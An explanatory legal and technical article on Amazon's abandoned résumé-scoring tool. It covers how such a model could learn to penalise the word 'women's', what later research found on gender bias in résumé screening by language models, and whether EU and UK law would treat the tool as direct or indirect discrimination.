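# Amazon's abandoned recruiting algorithm as a case of indirect discrimination

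## What did Amazon build, and what does discrimination law forbid?

Between 2014 and early 2017, a team at Amazon developed experimental software that read and scored résumés. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". After Reuters revealed this in October 2018, the tool became one of the most cited examples of bias in machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. No court ever ruled on the tool.

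Legal writers have nonetheless made it a stock example of indirect discrimination. In European Union and United Kingdom law, an employer discriminates indirectly by applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group, such as women, at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. United States law has near counterparts, called disparate impact and disparate treatment. It is not obvious whether a penalty on the word "women's" would be direct or indirect discrimination, and a court would need facts about the tool that nobody outside Amazon has.

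### The Edinburgh project

Almost everything publicly known about the tool comes from one article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 10 October 2018). Its sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project. Dastin quoted no internal document, and some of the details come from only one of the five.

The team worked in Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh and grew to around a dozen people. Amazon was about to hire on an enormous scale (its headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the date of the article, to 575,700), and it wanted to automate the search for good people. The article doesn't make clear which people the software was meant to assess. It describes programs that reviewed job applicants' résumés, but also a plan to crawl the web for people worth recruiting, who might never have applied to Amazon. Different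 models may have done different things. This matters for a legal claim because anyone comparing the tool's effects on women and men must first decide which women and men to count.

The engine gave ratings of one to five stars, as shoppers do for products. One of the five people said the aim was for somebody to feed in 100 résumés, and the engine would "spit out the top five, and we'll hire those."

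Amazon's team built about 500 models, which commentators call "the algorithm", for particular job functions and locations. The team taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from the résumés of past candidates. A model of this kind gives some terms more significance than others and scores a résumé based on the terms it contains, though Dastin did not report what type of model Amazon used or how it combined the terms. Skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of computer code, counted for little, presumably because nearly everyone listed them. Verbs more common on the résumés of male engineers counted in an applicant's favour. The article's examples, "executed" and "captured", come from a single person.

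Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had found that, for software developer jobs and other technical posts, the tool did not treat men and women alike. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name. Dastin attributed this to the male-dominated training data.

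Amazon then edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the people who spoke to Dastin thought the models might still sort people in other ways that disadvantaged women. By the start of 2017 executives had lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team.

Bias was only one of the reasons Amazon abandoned the tool, and possibly not the main one. Because of problems with the underlying data, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were close to random. The British trade publication Recruiter similarly reported in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) that Amazon gave up the project for many reasons, including that it never returned strong candidates. The tool seems to have been bad at its job in general, so the popular picture of an effective tool with one flaw is probably wrong.

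One source told Dastin that Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the tool for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was going to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. Amazon uses machine learning in hiring today. In an undated account on its website, it describes a system that, for some types of role, moves certain applicants forward before any recruiter has reviewed their résumés, while recruiters look at all the others. Amazon also says it regularly checks whether its tools benefit all demographic groups similarly. The account does not mention the Edinburgh tool, and findings about either system should not be applied to the other.

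### Whether anyone used it

The people who spoke to Dastin said Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when they searched for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. According to Amazon, however, the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Amazon gave no further details, but it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

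Amazon's denial seems to have been added to the story later. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Arab News, 2018), which looks like an earlier version of the same article, does not include it. In that version, Amazon declines to comment on the recruiting engine and says it is committed to workplace diversity and equality. The claim that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations is already there. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018), published in Fortune, also added the denial in an update. If this order of events is right, Amazon was responding to a text that already contained the claim about recruiters, and it chose wording that did not contradict that claim.

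Both accounts can be true. A recruiter who glances at a ranked list while looking for people to contact has perhaps not "evaluated" anyone, in the sense of assessing an applicant for a decision. But a recruiter who reads only the top of the list has treated the people at the bottom differently, whatever the company calls it. *Recruiter* gave an account between these two, reporting without a source that Amazon used the tool only in a trial or development phase and never rolled it out to a larger group. Whether Amazon's denial is accurate is a separate question from how much it would help the company in a lawsuit.

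### What nobody has reported

The biggest gap is that Dastin did not report which label Amazon used. In machine learning, a label is the outcome attached to each past example, which the model learns to predict. For a hiring tool, it might be whether the person got an interview, got the job, or later earned good reviews from a manager. It might also be only that someone had sent Amazon the résumé. These labels would produce very different tools.

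The tool's selection rates, meaning the share of women and the share of men it recommended, are unknown. The size of the penalties is unknown too. The word "women's" may have lowered an applicant's rating by a small fraction of a star or by most of its stars. It is also unknown how many of the 500 models had the problem, in which countries recruiters saw the results, and whether the models had any direct information about a person's sex.

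Scholars have had to fill these gaps with assumptions, which they do not always identify as such. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023), an otherwise careful legal analysis, states that "the main culprit for the disparity was unequal hiring rates", because Amazon had mostly hired men for technical roles. Dastin reported only that most of the résumés came from men. A company can hire mostly men even when its hiring rates are equal. If 80 men and 20 women apply for ten jobs, and eight men and two women get them, one in ten of each group is hired. Amazon's hiring rates may well have been unequal, but there is no public evidence either way.

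Other retellings contain plain mistakes, some of which would change the legal analysis. Two days after the Reuters article, Goodman (2018) wrote in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, that Amazon had ended the project after just a year. In fact, Amazon found the problem in 2015, and the team carried on until about the start of 2017. Goodman also wrote that the software had learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, but it had learned from résumés people had submitted to the company, whether or not it hired them. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) repeats the mistake about Amazon's own workforce and adds that the model associated non-white people with a lack of success, though the Reuters article does not mention race.

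Dastin's sources said the tool gave some applicants a lower score on a list that human recruiters could consult. A low score can amount to a rejection if recruiters read only the top five names, but none of the sources told Dastin that the tool rejected anyone by itself. Later accounts commonly get this wrong. *Could you be fired by a robot*, on the British legal news site Legal Cheek, says the algorithm filtered CVs with the word "women" out of the recruitment process, and as late as 2026 *Designing for Ethical AI* says it filtered out people who had attended women-only colleges.

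Papers are also imprecise about the dates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) refers to "the 2018 Amazon case", which could suggest that the tool was running in 2018, but that is the year of the news story. Weerts and colleagues place the development in 2017, when the team no longer existed.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The main EU law on sex discrimination at work is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), which, like all directives, each member state must write into its own national law. Article 14 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in access to employment, including "selection criteria and recruitment conditions", so it covers methods of ranking résumés.

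Article 2 defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs where a person is "treated less favourably on grounds of sex" than someone else in a comparable situation. The comparison can be hypothetical, so it is enough that a man in a woman's position would have been treated better. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one sex at "a particular disadvantage" compared with people of the other, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary".

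The UK's *Equality Act 2010* draws much the same distinction. Under section 13, person A discriminates directly against person B if, "because of a protected characteristic, A treats B less favourably" than other people. The law protects nine characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. Section 19 covers indirect discrimination, which the official *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* describe as a policy that "applies in the same way for everybody" but especially disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. A must apply a provision, criterion or practice to B, and must also apply it, or be prepared to apply it, to people who do not share B's characteristic. It must put people who share the characteristic, including B personally, at a particular disadvantage. Finally, A must be unable to show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

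Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has also let a person without the characteristic claim if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as people who have it. This would seem to cover a man whose résumé contained the word "women's" because he had coached a women's football team. He could not have relied on the section while the Edinburgh team was at work, but he might now be able to use it against an employer with a similar tool.

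Intention does not distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, though many people assume it does. Indirect discrimination depends on the effects of a practice, and the employer's intention is irrelevant, as *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, points out. Direct discrimination does not require intention either. Kelly-Lyth (2025) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination*, a set of training slides by a barrister, that it covers implicit bias, where the person deciding is unaware of any prejudice. (The American concept of disparate treatment is narrower and requires intent or an explicit classification.) An employer can therefore discriminate directly without meaning to. Amazon evidently had no wish to penalise women, but that would not settle which kind of discrimination its tool involved.

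Discrimination is direct if the employer treats a woman worse on grounds of her sex, and indirect if the employer relies on something else that disadvantages women more than men. The classification matters because employers have much broader defences against a claim of indirect discrimination. For direct sex discrimination in recruitment, the Directive allows member states little more than one narrow exception, for jobs in which a characteristic related to sex is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". Indirect discrimination may be justified by any legitimate aim, provided that the means are proportionate. Weerts and colleagues describe the classification as a decision about whether the employer, the victim or society at large should bear the burden of inequality.

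### The order of a case

*Kalliri* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about a height requirement, shows how the parts fit together. In 2007 Maria-Eleni Kalliri applied to enter the competition for places at the Greek police schools. Greek law required all candidates, men and women, to be at least 1.70 metres tall, and she was 1.68 metres. Her local police station returned her papers, she sued, and an appeal court in Athens ruled for her. Two ministers appealed, and Greece's highest administrative court asked the EU court how to interpret EU law. The EU court applied a 1976 directive because the deadline for putting the 2006 directive into national law had not yet passed when Kalliri applied, but the definitions are the same in both.

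A claim of indirect discrimination first requires a protected characteristic and an area of life that the law covers. In Kalliri's case, these were sex and access to public employment. A woman scored by a résumé tool could establish both just as easily.

Next the claimant, the person who brings the case, has to identify the neutral practice she is challenging. Kalliri could point to a single sentence in a presidential decree. The Court held that the decree was not direct discrimination, because it treated all candidates the same whatever their sex, and then considered whether it was indirect discrimination. The practice is harder to identify with Amazon's tool. It might be the use of the scores as a whole, one of the 500 models, or the penalty on the word "women's". A court might well doubt that this penalty is neutral even in appearance, and the claim would then be one of direct discrimination.

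Indirect discrimination also requires a particular disadvantage. The test in *Kalliri* was whether the rule worked to the disadvantage of "far more women than men". The Greek court had already found that many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 metres, and this was enough without counting the women the police had turned away. There is no similar common knowledge about how men and women use 50,000 résumé terms. Some women's résumés would have contained the word "women's" and others would not, and a woman who wrote that she had "executed" a project might even have gained from the tool. The overall effect on women would depend on numbers that Amazon never published.

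Under Article 19 of the Directive, the claimant need only establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was no breach. According to Weerts and colleagues, the claimant's evidence may include statistics but does not have to.

The Greek rule failed at the last step, justification. The Court accepted that a properly functioning police force is a legitimate aim, but not that a minimum height served that aim well. Some police work, such as directing traffic or helping the public, does not clearly require much physical force, and where it does, strength is not necessarily linked to height. Until 2003, Greece had set the minimum for women at 1.65 metres, and its armed forces, port police and coast guard still accepted women from 1.60 metres. Above all, the police could have tested physical ability directly, which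 would have put women at less of a disadvantage. The final decision belonged to the Greek court, but the ruling left it little room to uphold the rule.

The same reasoning readily applies to hiring software, which uses the words on a résumé as a proxy for being good at a job, much as height was used as a proxy for fitness. An employer would have to show that the scores identified good workers and that no other method would have worked as well while doing less harm. That is hard to do if the results are close to random.

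All this is hypothetical for Amazon. The company says it never used the tool, so Weerts and colleagues assume "for the sake of our argument" that somebody deployed it in the EU. One has to imagine an employer who chose among real applicants by their scores, in a country where EU or UK law applies, and a woman with a low score who found out and brought a claim. One also has to assume the missing numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. A penalty of a tenth of a star would give her a much weaker case than one that took her from five stars to three.

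## How did the model learn to mark women down?

As far as anyone has reported, nobody at Amazon instructed the software to penalise the word "women's"; it learned to do so in training. The usual explanation, that most of the training résumés came from men, is incomplete, because a model can learn from data that is nine-tenths male without penalising the word. Whether it does depends largely on the label, meaning the outcome it is trained to predict, and Amazon has never disclosed the label it used.

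Amazon has not published its method. The simplest model that fits Dastin's description is a weighted list of words. The real models may have been more complicated, but this one is enough to show how a penalty can arise.

### From words to weights

A common starting point is the "bag of words", which uses a fixed vocabulary, such as Amazon's 50,000 terms, to turn each résumé into a row of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 for every term that appears and a 0 for every term that doesn't. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) used this method, among others, to predict people's occupations from online biographies, and described it as still widely used, especially where people need to interpret the model. The method discards word order and meaning. "Women's chess club captain" becomes four 1s, and nothing in the row shows that the first word has to do with sex and the last with leadership.

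A technique called logistic regression then gives every term a weight, positive or negative. To score a new résumé, the program adds up the weights of the terms it contains, plus a constant:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the 0 or 1 for a term, each w is that term's weight, and b is the constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total, z, into a probability. During training, the computer adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels of the past examples as closely as possible. Programmers usually add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, which keeps rare words from having too much influence on the result.

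The weights are measured in log-odds. The odds of being hired are the number of people hired divided by the number not hired, so a one-in-five chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In a model with a single term and no regularisation, the term's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds for résumés with the term to the odds for résumés without it. If the odds are the same, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero.

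A model like this would give little weight to common coding skills, much as Dastin's sources described. Many systems also use Tf-Idf, which discounts terms that appear in many documents and would have a similar effect.

### A company that hires fewer women

A hypothetical company has 1,000 past résumés, 900 from men and 100 from women. It hired 180 of the men (20%) and 10 of the women (10%). The word "women's" appears on 30 of the women's résumés and none of the men's, and the company hired three of those 30 women. Each résumé's label records whether the company hired the applicant.

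| Résumés | Hired | Not hired | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 3 | 27 | 0.111 |
| Without "women's" | 187 | 783 | 0.239 |

The word's weight is ln[(3/27)/(187/783)], or about −0.77, which cuts the odds of success by slightly more than half. The model gives a résumé a 19% chance of success without the word and a 10% chance with it.

In this example, the word "women's" helps predict hiring only because it indicates the applicant's sex. The company hired 10% of the women who used it (3 of 30) and 10% of the women who did not (7 of 70). If the data also had a column for sex, the model would apply the whole penalty to that column and give "women's" a weight of zero. The word gets a negative weight because sex is left out of the data, although leaving it out sounds like a safeguard.

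If the company had hired women at the same rate as men, it would have hired 20 of the 100 women, including six of the 30 who used the word. The odds of being hired would be 6/24 with the word and 194/776 without it, both 0.25, so the word's weight would be zero. Nine-tenths of the résumés would still come from men, so the imbalance alone does not create a penalty, at least when the label is past hiring.

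A shortage of women does make the weights less reliable. A company that hired everyone at a rate of 20% would hire six of the 30 women on average, but about one time in eight it would hire three or fewer by chance, and a model trained on those decisions would learn a penalty much like the one above. Some of Amazon's 500 models may have had very few women to learn from. But chance should produce a bonus for the word "women's" about as often as a penalty, and the effects Dastin's sources described all disadvantaged women.

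### A penalty without biased hiring

The label could instead have recorded whether a person had applied to Amazon, with 1 for a résumé the company had received and 0 for a profile from the wider pool. Amazon's plan included crawling the web for people worth recruiting, and one way to do that is to train a model to find people who resemble past applicants.

Suppose the word "women's" is on 3% of past applicants' résumés and 10% of the profiles in the wider pool. Its weight is ln[(0.03/0.97)/(0.10/0.90)], or about −1.28. The penalty is heavier than in the first example, although no recruiter has treated a woman unfairly. These percentages would result if 30% of women in both groups used the word, and women were a tenth of past applicants but a third of the pool. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026), a review of the mathematics of bias, measures this kind of skew with a selection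 ratio, which divides how common something is in the training data by how common it is in the population. Here the ratio is 0.3. With this label the usual explanation is correct, since the shortage of women among past applicants produces the whole penalty.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained models to predict each person's occupation. The label was the occupation stated in the biography's first sentence, so it did not depend on any employer's opinion, and the models predicted it from the rest of the text. Even so, the bag-of-words model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model correctly identified. Across occupations, the model tended to be worse at recognising whichever sex was in the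 minority. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would therefore find a group with a higher proportion of men than the profession has.

Dastin wrote that the models learned by "observing patterns in resumes submitted to the company". That description fits models that scored resumes by their resemblance to earlier ones at least as well as it fits models that learned from past hiring decisions. Some scholars assume the models learned from hiring decisions, including Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*.

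Managers' later reviews of the people hired are another possible label. These reviews concern actual work, but the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that stereotypes about competence can bias them against women. They also exist only for people the company hired, so any bias in hiring has already shaped the sample.

What went wrong therefore depends on what the model was trained to predict, which is unknown. If it learned from hiring decisions, the people who made them may be at fault, and Amazon's past hiring rates would be the obvious evidence. If it learned to find people who resembled past applicants, Amazon could have hired fairly and still built a model with the same penalty, because the model treated that resemblance as a sign of merit. A claimant who made the wrong assumption about the training could spend a lot of effort proving something irrelevant.

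### Two readings of a hiring gap

Weerts and colleagues, who assume that Amazon's hiring rates were unequal, offer two possible reasons for such a gap.

One possible explanation is measurement bias. Hiring decisions are an imperfect measure of how good people are, and they may have undervalued women. A model that copies those decisions would also copy the error, making sex a hidden factor in its scores. Weerts and colleagues connect this with formal equality, the idea that a protected characteristic should play no part in a decision. The other possibility is that the decisions were accurate but conditions were unequal. Women may have been systematically discouraged from technical careers, which would leave fewer suitable female candidates. This is a matter of substantive equality, which takes people's different starting positions into account.

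Ahmad and colleagues give a definition of label bias that makes the difference precise. They distinguish the observed label Y from an ideal, error-free label Y*. For a group a, the bias is the average difference between the two probabilities, given what is known about each person (X):

B(a) = E[P(Y* = 1 | X, A = a) − P(Y = 1 | X, A = a)]

Suppose the women in the example of the 1,000 résumés were as good as the men. Then 20 of the 100 women deserved a job and only ten got one, so the label bias is ten percentage points. If only ten deserved a job, the bias is zero. The résumés, the labels and the weight of −0.77 are the same in both cases, because the training data record what the company decided but not whether it was right.

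If a model has good measures of qualifications but still penalises the word "women's", that suggests the hiring decisions it learned from were biased. Had the company hired fewer women because they had less experience, and their résumés showed it, the model could have relied on experience, and penalising "women's" as well would have added little to its accuracy. Such a penalty isn't conclusive evidence of bias, because résumés leave out too much. It is also of little use as evidence in Amazon's case, because the company's models were apparently bad at recognising qualified people.

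Evidence from outside Amazon makes it plausible that recruiters undervalued women. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that most field experiments, in which researchers send employers matched applications, find discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones. Software development is male-dominated, but the experiments did not test Amazon. Both readings could also be true, since unequal conditions may have kept some women from applying while recruiters undervalued some of those who did. Weerts and colleagues warn against reducing this to "bias in = bias out", because people construct data sets, and the social processes behind them deserve scrutiny too.

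The distinction also affects what an employer can say in its defence. If past hiring decisions were wrong about women, a model's high rate of agreement with them is a poor sign of its quality.

### Why deleting the word was not enough

The simple model shows why Dastin's sources doubted that Amazon's edits had solved the problem. Suppose that 20 of the 100 women also mention netball, that no men do, and that the company hired two of the 20. The weight of "netball" is then about −0.76, almost the same as that of "women's", and deleting "women's" does not change it.

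Weaker proxies are harder to spot. A term that appears on 40% of women's résumés and 10% of men's would have a weight of only about −0.16 if the company hired the people who used it at the usual rates for their sex, and nobody reading a list of 50,000 weights would notice it. But in a model that weighs each term separately, five such terms on one résumé would lower an applicant's score about as much as the word "women's".

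Parasurama and Sedoc tested how well deleting text from real résumés hides an applicant's gender. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often apply for different kinds of work, which would make them easy to tell apart, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same level of degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 174,000 résumés from each sex. They then trained models to predict the applicant's gender and deleted more and more of the text.

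The table gives the results as AUROC scores. Given one randomly chosen résumé from a woman and one from a man, the score is the probability that the model rates the woman's as more likely to be a woman's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. BigBird, a neural network for long documents, can also pick up context and style.

| Deleted from the résumés | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
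| Nothing | Tf-Idf with logistic regression | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Tf-Idf with logistic regression | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words | Tf-Idf with logistic regression | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Tf-Idf with logistic regression | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 5,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.76 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.72 |
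| Also the 20,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.54 |

The list of gendered words included "womens", "sorority" and "fraternity", so the experiment covered Amazon's fix and went well beyond it. But "gamma", "zeta" and "omega", Greek letters of the sort used in sorority and fraternity names, were among the words that best predicted gender afterwards. So were "Wellesley", the name of a women's college in Massachusetts, and "grace" and "hopper", presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing.

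Many of the words that signal gender would not occur to a person drawing up a list. "Married" was a strong sign of a man. In *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, an interview published by Emory's Goizueta Business School, Parasurama said that men are much more likely to use the word on a résumé, and also find it easier to mention their children, because employers tend to reward fathers and penalise mothers. Parasurama and Sedoc concluded in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (2022) that the words that predict gender go far beyond those that sound masculine or feminine. Dastin's source remembered "executed" and "captured", but neither is among the 20 verbs that most strongly predicted a man in their earlier study. A list made at one company might therefore not work at another.

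Deletion can also make a hiring model perform worse. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants the firms had called back, and tested it on the shortened résumés. They could lower the AUROC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without hurting the callback model's performance, but further deletions made its predictions worse. These results probably overstate how well deletion hides gender, because they did not retrain the gender model after removing the most predictive features, and a retrained model might have found new signs of gender in the remaining text.

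*Bias in Bios* reports a similar result with less information. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so guessing would be right half the time. A bag-of-words model identified the person's gender 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. The researchers judged that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

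They also looked at which words the neural network relied on to predict occupations. After they deleted the pronouns and names, it gave more weight to the word "women". Likewise, in the example of the 1,000 résumés, "women's" has a penalty only because the model has no column for sex. Deletion narrowed the gaps between the sexes and left accuracy roughly the same, but some occupations still had large gaps.

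Both studies are several years old, and they measured whether a model could work out a person's gender. A model that can do this need not treat women worse because, as Parasurama and Sedoc point out, it would also have to learn from biased data. Their results show that deleting words is a weak defence when the data are biased.

### Language models that read résumés

Instead of training a model on its own records, an employer can now ask a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots, to score résumés. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to give answers they approve of. The employer supplies no label, so neither of the toy explanations applies directly. Unlike Amazon's model, these models favour women in many experiments.

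In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one male and one female, and the model had to decide whether to invite each for a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 later models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini (released in March 2026), showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that developers' further training reversed the bias and later reduced it, but they did not test this.

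Gaps can be larger under realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These additions produced differences in interview rates of up to 12%, and wherever there was a gender gap it favoured women. Telling the models to avoid bias did not solve the problem, but finding the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender and neutralising them usually brought the gaps below 1%. This is a more thorough version of what Amazon tried, because it acts on the model's internal representation of gender rather than on a list of words.

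Other studies have mostly found similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises a study by Rozado that found a preference for women in nearly all of 22 models, across 70 professions. It also describes JobFair, a test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It contrasts these with a third study, in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it assessed candidates.

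*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them recommended paying her less, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap, and traced part of it to wording. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and description, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". All five models gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. The researchers then swapped the descriptions between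 men and women on 300 of the résumés and had four of the models answer once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, whether the name was male or female, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. This resembles the advantage Amazon's tool gave to verbs such as "executed". But some of the descriptions, such as "business leader", could pass for real qualifications, so part of the effect may be legitimate.

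In the experiment closest to the Amazon case, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A man's version might list a robotics club and building computers, while a woman's might list baking. The models tested scored 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when identifying the intended gender. Without any of these details, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47, no better than guessing. It scored 0.77 with languages and activities, and 0.98 with all four.

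Tan and colleagues then had 18 models score the résumés for each job. Men's versions ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. When the models compared each version with a plain résumé, men did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates and women did better among Malay and Indian ones. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less about a candidate's gender and ethnicity. Membership in a robotics club may also be relevant to a person's suitability for a technical job.

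The experiments suggest that developers may have trained their models to be careful with obvious signs of gender, such as names, while subtler signs may still favour men. But the experiments differ in their models, jobs and questions, and Keita and colleagues found that male names and titles sometimes raised salary estimates on their own. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a study by Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, used about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs with names removed. GPT-4o gave above-median scores to 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men, while Llama 4 Maverick gave them to 51.8% of women and 55.8% of men. These gaps are not necessarily bias, because the men and women may have differed in experience.

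Some of the measured differences may also be artefacts of the tests. Models can change their answers when someone rewords the question or reorders the candidates. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which the effects of ties and candidate order were about as large as the demographic effects under study. An employer could therefore change a model's results by changing its instructions, and a test of one version of a tool may be weak evidence about the version that rejected a particular applicant.

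## Would a court call this direct or indirect discrimination?

An employer whose tool discriminates directly cannot defend it by showing that it works. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that insurers could not use gender to set premiums. It did so even though gender helps to predict claims, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024). If the discrimination is indirect, an employer can try to justify it.

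The classification also changes what a claimant has to prove. In an indirect case, she must show that the tool put women as a group at a disadvantage. In a direct case, she must show that the employer treated her worse because of her sex, regardless of how other women fared. That means establishing the reason for her low score, which may be harder than comparing men's and women's results.

### The usual view and its critics

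Many writers assume that a model can discriminate directly only if it receives each applicant's sex as an input. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, which mentions Amazon's tool, defines direct discrimination as explicitly using attributes such as gender and race as features. Weerts and colleagues link this assumption to American law, under which leaving sex out of the model would normally be enough to avoid disparate treatment.

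On this view, Amazon's tool discriminated indirectly unless its models took an applicant's sex as an input. If a model did, and lowered women's scores because of it, the discrimination would be direct on any view.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth challenged this consensus in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They accept that indirect discrimination has an important role, but call a narrow focus on it "both normatively undesirable and legally flawed". The British government had already allowed for the possibility of direct discrimination by algorithm in 2018, when it resisted a proposal on discriminatory automated decisions at work. Kelly-Lyth reports in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) that the government thought the Equality Act already protected workers against "direct or indirect discrimination by computer or algorithm-based decisions".

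The argument builds on a distinction the UK Supreme Court drew in 2009, in a case about admissions to JFS, a Jewish school in London. Kelly-Lyth quotes the passage in her training slides. A decision can be directly discriminatory because its ground was "inherently racial", however good the motive, or because the reason for it was "subjectively racial". The same distinction applies to sex. A criterion is inherently discriminatory if it is so closely linked to sex that using it amounts to using sex. A decision is subjectively discriminatory if sex influenced the person who made it, consciously or not.

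In *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence*, Allen and Masters give the example of gym software that recorded everyone with the title "Doctor" as male. They treat this as direct discrimination, even without intent. It is an easier case than Amazon's because the gym's software did use sex, which it guessed from the title.

### The inextricable link

The leading EU case on inherently discriminatory criteria is *Dekker* (1990), in which a Dutch employer turned down a pregnant applicant. According to inimoigustegiid.ee's summary of the judgment, *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, the Court reasoned that only women can be refused a job because they are pregnant, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination. This was so even though most women who apply for a job are not pregnant, and the financial loss the employer expected did not justify the refusal.

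The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, had reached a similar result a few months earlier in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming at a leisure centre. She got in free and he had to pay, because entry was free for people of state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. According to XpertHR's *Gender-based criteria are directly discriminatory*, the judges asked whether the person would have received the same treatment but for his or her sex. Mr James won by three votes to two, without having to prove that the council had his sex in mind. Stephen Sedley, a retired judge, later described the case in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* column as an "apparently obvious case of indirect discrimination".

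In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU court held that a person's country of birth was not inseparable from their ethnicity. A credit company had carried out an extra identity check on an EU citizen because he was born outside the EU, and he complained of discrimination based on ethnic origin. The court reasoned that ethnic origin depends on many factors and that a country may contain more than one ethnic group.

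*WABE* (2021) concerned employers who restricted religious symbols at work. The Court held that banning all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, because "every person may have a religion or belief". Banning only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, since some religions require their followers to wear something large, such as a head covering.

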